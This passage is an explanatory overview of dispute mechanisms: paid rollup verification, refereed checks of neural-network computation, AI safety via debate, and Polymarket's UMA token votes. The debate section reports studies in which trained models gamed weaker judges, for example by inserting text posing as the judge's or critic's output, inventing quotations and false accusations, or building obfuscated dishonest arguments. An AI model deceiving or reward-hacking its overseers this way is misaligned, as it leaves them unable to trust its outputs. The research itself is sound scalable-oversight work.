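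Another option is to pay people for doing the computation, whether or not they find anything. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, study schemes that pay registered accounts for proof that they have run a rollup's transactions. One operator can run the transactions once and submit proofs from dozens of accounts, so the rollup may pay for 30 checkers and get one. If running a node costs c and each extra account costs d, and adding accounts never shrinks the total reward, the largest number of independent operators that can each settle for a single account is

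1 + 2d/c.

If d is small, an existing operator can gain more of the reward by registering another account than a newcomer can by setting up a node. The remedy is to make each account do work that the operator cannot reuse. In the TRACE scheme, each account has to produce a cryptographic proof about the record of the computation, and the account's key affects nearly every stage of the calculation. An older scheme, Proof of Diligence, requires only a short calculation on the record's hash, which somebody could copy from another operator.

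Anchuri and colleagues measured the cost of an extra TRACE account on Arbitrum One at $0.91 an hour, which supports only two independent operators. Making the record 16 times longer raises the number to 29, but also makes every honest operator do more work. Shrinking the total reward once there are too many accounts supports 30 operators at the original cost. Neither scheme prevents an operator from selling the record to others who haven't run anything, though TRACE's designer argues that the record is too large to be worth sending.

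### Neural networks and rounding errors

Refereed delegation would be useful for customers who pay somebody else to run or train an AI model, because a provider could save money by substituting a smaller model. But honest providers can get different results. Most numbers in a neural network are stored in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 100 million before adding 1 gives 1. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results often differ in the last digits.

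If two providers' results differ by even one digit because they used different kinds of chip, their hashes won't match, and the referee would treat this as a dispute. It would repeatedly halve the disputed computation until one operation remained, run that operation on its own chip, and take the bond of whichever provider had used a different kind of chip. Ye and colleagues note that both Arbitrum and Optimism avoid the problem by removing floating-point arithmetic from the programs they referee. That is hardly an option for ordinary neural networks.

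Verde, which the company Gensyn published in 2025, uses a companion library of mathematical operations that fixes the order of additions on every chip, so honest providers get identical results. If two providers disagree about a trained model, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one multiplication of two matrices, and repeats only that operation. This preserves the guarantee that one honest provider is enough, but every provider has to use the library and give up the faster routines that chip makers tune for their own hardware.

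*TAO*, whose formula for fines appeared earlier, lets providers use their normal software and accepts results that are close enough. It sets two error limits for each operation. One is the largest rounding error that is mathematically possible. The other is based on measurements from several kinds of chip and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. If a disputed result exceeds the mathematical limit, the referee can reject it by calculation alone. If it exceeds only the measured limit, a small committee repeats the operation and votes. A correct ruling then requires most of the committee to be honest, rather than just one party.

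A provider could also exploit a tolerance by pushing every operation slightly in one direction while staying within the limits. *TAO* tested attacks of this kind, and all of them failed against the measured limits. The limits have to apply to single operations because small differences can grow. In a language model, a difference in the last digit occasionally changes the next word, which then affects the rest of the text.

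If the shop's contract had required the translation firm to run a particular model on the catalogue, a referee could find out whether it did. But repeating a step of a computation can't settle whether the German reads well, which is why AI debate still needs a judge and the prediction market Polymarket sends bonded challenges to a vote of token holders.

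## AI debate: two models argue before a weaker judge

A referee can settle a dispute about a computation by running one step of it, but many questions people ask AI systems can't be settled this way. Somebody has to judge whether a contract is well drafted or a translation reads well, and the model that did the work may know more than that person. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second model of equal ability to help the judge. Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The verdict alone determines their rewards, and one model gains what the other loses.

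The proposal is mainly a way to train models. Two copies of a model debate many questions and learn to win more often, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. If honest answers win, the model learns to give honest answers, and users can later ask it questions without a debate. Unlike lawyers in court, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one. Human time is expensive, so the judge is often a weaker model instead of a person.

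### From a large program to one version number

Suppose a model has written a change to a shop's software that is too long for the shop's engineer to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about such code could go:

1. The reviewing model claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
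2. The model that wrote the code traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer objects to one step, which calls a library, a package of code that somebody else wrote. It says the library does not behave as the trace assumes.
4. The writer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the shop's live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

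The engineer can now look up the version number and decide who is right. The two sides have narrowed a large disagreement to a small one, as in a blockchain dispute game, but they did it in ordinary language.

Checking the version number tells the engineer little about the rest of the code. If the writer is right about the number, the engineer has to infer that the code is sound from the fact that a capable reviewer, trying to win, had no better objection. Similarly, a novice who can't directly judge the opening moves in a game of Go can still learn something about them by watching two experts finish the game and counting the score.

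### Why honesty should win

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It rests on three premises:

1. Every false answer has a flaw that a debate can narrow down to something the judge can check.
2. The opponent can find that flaw.
3. The judge recognises a real flaw when the opponent points it out, and is not taken in by an invented one.

A little arithmetic shows why all three matter. Suppose the opponent finds the flaw in a false answer with probability f, and invents a flaw if it finds none. The judge accepts a real flaw with probability g and an invented one with probability h. A false answer then loses with probability fg + (1 − f)h, while a true answer loses with probability h. The advantage of honesty is the difference between them:

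f(g − h).

Suppose the opponent finds 90% of the flaws in false answers and invents a flaw when it finds none, and the judge accepts 90% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones. A false answer then loses 83% of the time and a true one 20%, which gives honesty an advantage of 63 percentage points. If the opponent finds only 5% of flaws, the advantage shrinks to 3.5 points. It disappears if the judge accepts invented flaws as readily as real ones. Training must also be good enough for the models to discover the advantage.

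Irving and colleagues proved how much debate could achieve with ideal debaters. In their theorem, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that it can solve within that time. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose answers have a short proof. With two debaters, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting the primes below an enormous number and finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

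The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge follows its program without error. In effect, f and g are 1 and h is 0.

The proposal's first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, so this test left out most of the ways a model can lie in words.

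### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but finding its factors can take far more work. The liar says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but may not be able to tell which. If it guesses, the liar divides that range in two and makes the same claims again. After 20 rounds there could be about a million ranges, at most two of which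 contain a factor. A debate that follows a single path will almost certainly end on a true statement, and the liar will win.

The honest debater can object that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step anyone checks looks right.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the primes example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest side could explain why factors are hard to find. Their physics debates worried them more. A debater there could defend a false answer by picking a related claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong. The debater argued from that claim to the answer, then defended the claim in the same way. If the chances are independent, five such claims are all true only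 about 3% of the time, so the debater soon has several false assumptions to build on, without needing to know which ones are false.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that limit the work an honest debater has to do. In the simplest version, one model writes out its full argument, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

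This prevents obfuscation because a person could check every step, so an honest opponent can find the bad one by checking them all. It works only if such an argument exists and the model can write it. For the shop's software, the model would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that experts are often rightly confident of an answer without being able to give this kind of argument, because they rely on experience and intuition.

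When people's judgements vary, the protocol also limits how much errors in predicting those judgements can affect the final answer. Suppose a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, human raters vote, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument, so the protocol requires that changing the judgements' probabilities by one percentage point change the probability of the final answer by at most K points, for some small K.

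The number of judgements grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires tens of millions of votes on the disputed step, so the fixed number of judgements is still too large to be practical. The theory also assumes that the models can predict human judgements accurately, and it leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Estimating where the flaws are

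In the 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims without having to write out a complete argument. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the error and loses if it was wrong.

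Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can say that each has a 90% chance of being true and that the argument as a whole fails. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing. The honest side no longer has to find the flaw, because a dishonest prover wins only by finding a mistake in the estimates.

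Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with a limited amount of extra computation can, on average, match any dishonest prover. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument meets two conditions. The first is provability, which means that a single model of the prover's kind can correctly answer every question raised by breaking the argument into subclaims. The second is stability, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that this changes the conclusion is at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number.

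For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Somebody would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be true has a ρ of 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. The protocol is therefore useful only where stable arguments are available, but their absence doesn't help dishonest provers. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the proof by changing the definition of stability.

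Even a stable argument guarantees the honest prover only a very small average gain. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of five levels, that gain is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, although the last round alone can be worth almost a full point. The guarantee is meaningful only if the estimator's errors are smaller than this gain, and the computation the estimator needs is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Each additional subclaim per round also increases the computation more than eightfold.

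In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play the two roles on reading-comprehension questions. The models did not learn to reason truthfully. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find an honest equilibrium even if one exists in theory. But their model was very small and, before training, sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

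### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate did better when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, while Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), debate's advantage in these experiments arose when the single model in consultancy had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This requirement seriously handicaps consultancy, because a model in ordinary use can recommend the answer it thinks is right.

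Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic based on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding a critic raised the score by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. The critic helped only in pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and where the judge also checked the critic's objections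 instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this is the pattern the second and third premises predict.

A single independent criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The experiment therefore supports having a critic more than it supports the theory's long process of narrowing down the dispute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 human judges, using questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after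 it. With a single adviser, which again had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is less impressive than it looks. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have raised 41.3% to about 50%. Judging by the percentages, the groups also had just 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Combining judges produced better evidence. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the debates and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

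Debate did not reliably help when AI models were the judges:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly on their own, so debate could fix few of their answers and had many correct ones to spoil. A single adviser was no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with the adviser.

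Debate therefore seems to beat a single adviser when the opponent can supply something the judge lacks, such as a passage from a text the judge can't see or greater skill at finding mistakes in code. If the judge is as good as the critic, or doesn't check what the critic says, a second model adds little.

### Training models to debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an early attempt to train debaters, using questions about stories that the judge could not read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a harder and more realistic setting. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The training did not use the correct answers, so the model's reward depended on convincing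 the judge. In one version the model only submitted solutions, and in the other it also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text made to look as if the judge or a critic had written it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

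Rewards in training influenced the models' behavior more than instructions did. When Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, it gradually learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. Rewards also made the critic less honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything.

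In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by sampling many solutions to each of 28 problems and favouring those that the judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's most effective attacks instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single criticism provides most of the benefit.

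### Judges misled by persuasion

A critic can also win by getting the judge to accept flaws that do not exist, which raises h. In Kenton and colleagues' first trials, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate. Limiting each attack to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach models to mislead the judge unless the rules restrain them.

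They also weakened the judge by making it decide without reasoning first. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations in bold capitals, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply, although the replies also used capitals and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. This can happen under the formula. Suppose the critic finds every real flaw, and the judge accepts 95% of real flaws and 80% of invented ones. A true answer then wins 20% of the time and a false one 5%, so training still favours true answers. But the judge would reject four out of five correct answers, making the debate useless for settling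 an actual dispute.

Honest critics can also have trouble persuading a judge, even when they know where the mistake is. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with the correct answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would assess an argument by whether it fits their existing beliefs rather than by its logic, and suggested a majority vote of several judges as one possible remedy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) fixes the facts and conclusion of each speech and varies how the speech connects them, a method that could separate style from substance.

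Debate works less well when the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters is wider. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in every game as the stronger model improved.

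## Polymarket and UMA: bonded challenges that escalate to a token vote

Polymarket is a website where people bet on events such as elections, wars and sports results. Each bet is a token that pays $1 if its buyer was right and nothing otherwise. After the event, somebody has to report what happened, and no program can check the report by rerunning one step, as a rollup's referee does. Polymarket uses UMA to settle the result. UMA is a system in which the owners of a digital token, also called UMA, vote on disputed answers. Few answers go to a vote, because UMA's procedure is "optimistic", meaning it accepts an answer unless somebody puts up money to challenge it.

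### From a proposed answer to a vote

The procedure has four steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. A challenge opens a second round, with a new answer, a new bond and another two hours.
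4. If somebody challenges the second answer too, the question goes to UMA's voters. They discuss the evidence online for a day or two, submit secret votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.

A disputed bet takes four to six days to settle, according to Polymarket. The second round often avoids that wait, because many first answers are merely premature. UMA's voters still rule on the first answer, but their ruling settles only the first pair of bonds. The bet's outcome follows the second answer, as OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains.

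To vote, holders must stake their tokens by depositing them with UMA, and they have to wait a week to get them back. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens vote for it. Otherwise, the question goes to another round of voting. Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, holders who vote with the minority or don't vote lose 0.1% of their stake to the majority. UMA expects voters who cannot see each other's ballots to settle on the truth. Kleros relies on the same idea for its staked juries.

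These penalties add up over a year. A 2026 proposal on UMA's forum, *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, puts the annual reward for staking at 20.7%. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* counted nearly 2,000 disputed contracts in a year. If each needs one vote, a holder who misses or loses a tenth of the votes gives up nearly the whole reward. But the penalty for any single vote is so small that a voter with a large bet on the outcome can ignore it.

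### What a challenge is worth

PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle* gives the proposer's reward as $2. If a proposer expects others to catch every mistake, risking $750 for that reward is worthwhile only when the proposer is more than 99.7% sure of the answer.

A challenger can earn more. Under the rules UMA described in 2025, UMA takes $250 of the loser's $750 bond as a fee and splits the other $500 equally with the winner. Winning earns the challenger $250, and losing costs $750. A challenger with no bet on the event can therefore expect a profit only if the chance of winning is above 75%.

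People with a bet on the outcome will challenge on much weaker grounds. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) mentions a trader whose tokens would pay about $200,000 if the answer was "Yes". Challenging two "No" answers to force a vote costs at most $1,500, so that trader would find it worthwhile if the chance of winning was above about 0.7%. UMA acknowledges that some traders also make proposals and challenges just to move the betting odds. A larger bond would discourage them, but it would also discourage disinterested challengers.

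### Why most answers go unchallenged

UMA reports that 99.8% of answers stand without a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about 1%. Most bets have an obvious answer, and anyone who proposes a wrong one can expect the people who would lose money to notice. The verifier's dilemma is therefore less of a problem on Polymarket than on a rollup.

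Even the answers that people challenge are rarely wrong for reasons other than timing. In May 2025, by UMA's figures, people challenged 1.8% of answers. Half of those were premature, and most of the rest were correct. Only 0.1% of all answers were challenged and wrong for another reason. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in a ruling that the answer had come too early. UMA also reports that in 98% of votes, more than 90% of voters agree.

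Disputed bets tend to be large, so counting answers understates the importance of disputes. According to Bloomberg, the 230 contracts that went through the process in April 2026 had attracted more than $1 billion in trading. Figures in CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* (2026) imply that Polymarket's international site, where UMA settles disputes, traded about $27 billion that quarter. Trading in one month's disputed contracts was therefore equal to nearly 4% of the quarter's total, though the comparison is rough because some of the $1 billion changed hands before the quarter began.

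Votes also take up voters' time and cost money. In 2025 UMA's voters had to decide an average of six questions every two days, and sometimes more than 20. UMA said this workload could make them less accurate. Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, refunds voters' blockchain transaction fees, which averaged $584 per vote. Using this procedure for the $100 catalogue dispute would make sense only if almost every complaint were resolved before reaching a vote.

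### The cost of capture

The voters have the last word, so the procedure is only as safe as the vote. Liu and colleagues require that anyone able to force a false ruling must stand to lose at least as much as the ruling would bring them. For somebody who buys the votes, this can be written with five quantities. Let T be the number of staked tokens, v the price of a token, s the share of votes needed to win, and d the fraction of its value that the token loses after an attack. If a false ruling would bring the attacker G, buying the vote is unprofitable when

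sTvd > G.

UMA relies on d being large. If voters approved an obvious lie, people would lose trust in UMA and the token's price should collapse before the attackers could withdraw their stake, although UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says the token would probably keep some of its value. The procedure itself does not punish a dishonest majority, because whatever the majority chooses counts as the correct answer.

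Liu and colleagues applied a generous version of the condition to 3,029 disputed bets. They assumed that attackers would lose all the tokens they voted with, so d was 1. For G they used open interest, the total value of the bets outstanding. Even so, 24 bets failed the condition, and more would fail with a smaller d.

Attackers also have cheaper options than buying tokens. They can borrow tokens, return them after the vote and leave the lender with the loss. They can also bribe voters, who risk only the 0.1% penalty and whatever fall in the token's price they expect. Holders who already have enough votes don't need to buy any. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the five largest wallets had 45.6% of UMA's votes and the 13 largest had more than 65%.

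*SoK* also warns of a spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price, making the next attack cheaper. The price can also fall for other reasons. One voter complained on UMA's forum in 2026 that their tokens had lost 66% of their value in a year. If the number of staked tokens stayed the same, the cost of capture also fell by 66%.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two countries had not agreed to a deal when someone proposed "Yes" as the answer. Others challenged this answer, but UMA's voters upheld it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reported allegations that a single holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes.

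This implies a total of about 20 million votes. CryptoSlate also cites an estimate that 51% of all UMA tokens were worth $63 million, while traders had $120 million on Polymarket. That is about $1.40 a token. But most holders do not vote, so an attacker would not have needed 51% of all tokens. At the time, an answer needed half of the staked tokens, about 10 million tokens or $14 million.

The table shows the largest gain at which buying the vote from existing voters would still be unprofitable, under the old and current thresholds.

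| Fall in the token's price after an attack | Half of the stake needed | 65% of the stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $14 million | $18.2 million |
| 50% | $7 million | $9.1 million |
| 10% | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |

The trading volume of bets on the deal was about $7 million. The most anyone could have gained from a false ruling was probably less, because volume counts the same bet each time it is resold. If the whole $7 million had been at stake, buying half of the votes would have lost money only if the voting token had then fallen by more than half.

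The holder in the reports already had the tokens, so they risked much less. If the price had fallen by 10%, their 5 million tokens would have lost $700,000 in value. If the voters had chosen "No", the penalty would have been 5,000 tokens, worth about $7,000.

A quarter of the votes was not enough to win, so other voters must have supported "Yes". Some may have had bets of their own or made a mistake. *SoK* suggests that voters may also be afraid to vote for the truth when they can see a large holder backing a falsehood. Ballots are secret, but voters can announce their choices.

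Polymarket called the event "unprecedented" and promised better monitoring. It refused refunds because the bet had been settled according to the protocol. UMA said it was reviewing the case and working with Polymarket on improvements.

In April 2025 UMA's team proposed raising the required majority from 50% to 65% of the stake. The change would matter most against an attacker who buys tokens that nobody has staked. If others had staked 20 million tokens, such an attacker would need 20 million to hold half of the total stake, but 37 million to hold 65%.

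The higher threshold also makes it easier to block a ruling. About 92% of staked tokens took part in the average vote in early 2025. At that turnout, holders of just over 27% of the stake can prevent any answer from reaching 65%, compared with about 42% under the old threshold. If votes repeatedly fail to reach the threshold, UMA deletes the question without an answer.

UMA expects most blocked votes to succeed at the next attempt. In the year before the proposal, 13 of the 14 votes that fell short the first time passed in the second round, with an average majority of 77%. UMA took this as a sign of growing consensus, but by then voters could see which answer had been ahead, so some may have switched only to avoid the penalty.

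### When the dispute is about wording

The Ukraine dispute was about a fact, whether a deal had happened. Several of the largest disputes have been about what the question meant.

In 2025, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said a suit needed a tie or a matching set. People proposed and challenged both answers before UMA's voters chose "No", according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). The bet had attracted more than $200 million in trading. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

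A dispute in June 2026 was about whether a sale had to be confirmed, or only made, by a market's deadline. Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, announced on June 1 that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31. More than $60 million had been traded on whether it would sell any by May 31. Traders who had bet "Yes" argued that only the date of the sale mattered. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify, and the ruling was "No".

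In July, traders sued Polymarket over that ruling, according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite. The same month, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for determining the truth is open to manipulation.

An even larger dispute that June concerned a peace deal between the United States and Iran, on which traders had bet $345 million. The two countries announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

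EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (December 6, 2026) reported that people had challenged two "Yes" answers about activity in wallets attributed to bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto.

The cost-of-capture condition offers less protection when a question's wording is unclear. Liu and colleagues point out that the condition assumes a correct answer, which an ambiguous question may not have. The value of d is also likely to be small. If a majority chooses the reading that suits its bets, nobody can prove that it lied, so it has little reason to fear a collapse in the token's price.

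UMA's voters can also rule that the answer is unknown, in which case "Yes" and "No" tokens each pay half the full payout. Only 2% of the votes in Liu and colleagues' data ended that way, although it would be a natural compromise for an ambiguous question.

Polymarket tries to resolve unclear wording by publishing clarifications. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 of them, most of which appeared before anyone had proposed an answer. In 2025 UMA began showing them to voters in its voting app. Polymarket cannot overrule the vote on its international site, but a clarification gives it a lot of influence because voters who want to be in the majority know that everyone else has read it too.

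Clearer rules might prevent some disputes, but it is hard to tell which rules need work. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 bets, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to predict which ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that events after the bet opens, such as conflicting reports, matter more than the wording, though the models may also have been poor at spotting ambiguity.

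Language models did better at predicting the rulings. Wen and colleagues had five models decide 259 disputes by searching the web for information from before each ruling. The models agreed with the final ruling in 71% to 90% of cases. If UMA's voters were nearly unanimous in 98% of these cases, as UMA reports for its votes in general, then most of the rulings that even the best model disagreed with were nearly unanimous. Agreement between a model and UMA doesn't show that the ruling was right, particularly when the wording caused the dispute.

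### Voters with money on the outcome

UMA voters who have also bet on the outcome have a conflict of interest. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis of blockchain records, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

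Barron's (2026) found more conflicts of interest in a random sample of 50 votes from a recent four-month period. In 36 of those votes, some voters had active bets on the question, and all of them supported the answer that would pay them.

This pattern is worrying, but it does not prove that the bets determined the votes, because somebody who believes the answer is "Yes" may both bet on it and vote for it. Looking at how people voted when their bets conflicted with clear evidence would help tell these explanations apart. Neither figure measures how often voters with a stake in the outcome changed a result.

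Large voters can also move prices before the result is known. In a bet involving Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Barron's found that the odds seemed to shift because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a "Yes" vote online. A voter in that position could buy "Yes" tokens before announcing and profit from the shift, even if the final ruling was "No".

A prominent voter known as Scout told the *Journal* that he regularly voted on questions he had bet on. He argued that the only alternative was "morons" with no conflict of interest. His argument has some merit, since traders have a reason to learn the rules and follow the news closely, but they can give evidence without voting, as the parties in a court case do. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

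Polymarket told the *Journal* that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to a report on Webull. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and said improvements were coming. In an earlier interview with DL News, Lambur said people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion". UMA still weighs their votes by tokens, as it does for voters who have no bet.

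### Fewer proposers and more data sources

UMA has had more success in reducing careless answers. In August 2025 it approved a contract that lets Polymarket restrict who can propose an answer, although anyone can still challenge one. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that the first list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Critics called this a step towards centralisation and said clearer rules would help more.

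UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. By November the list had grown to 177 addresses, after UMA lowered the requirement to five proposals with at least 95% accuracy. A comparison of two months can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the kinds of bets that ended, but a large fall is plausible because many disputes came from premature answers. Disputes have still grown with the site. By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025.

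Polymarket has also taken some questions away from UMA's voters. A program can check whether bitcoin's price rose in a given hour, so Polymarket now settles such bets with an automatic price feed from Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains.

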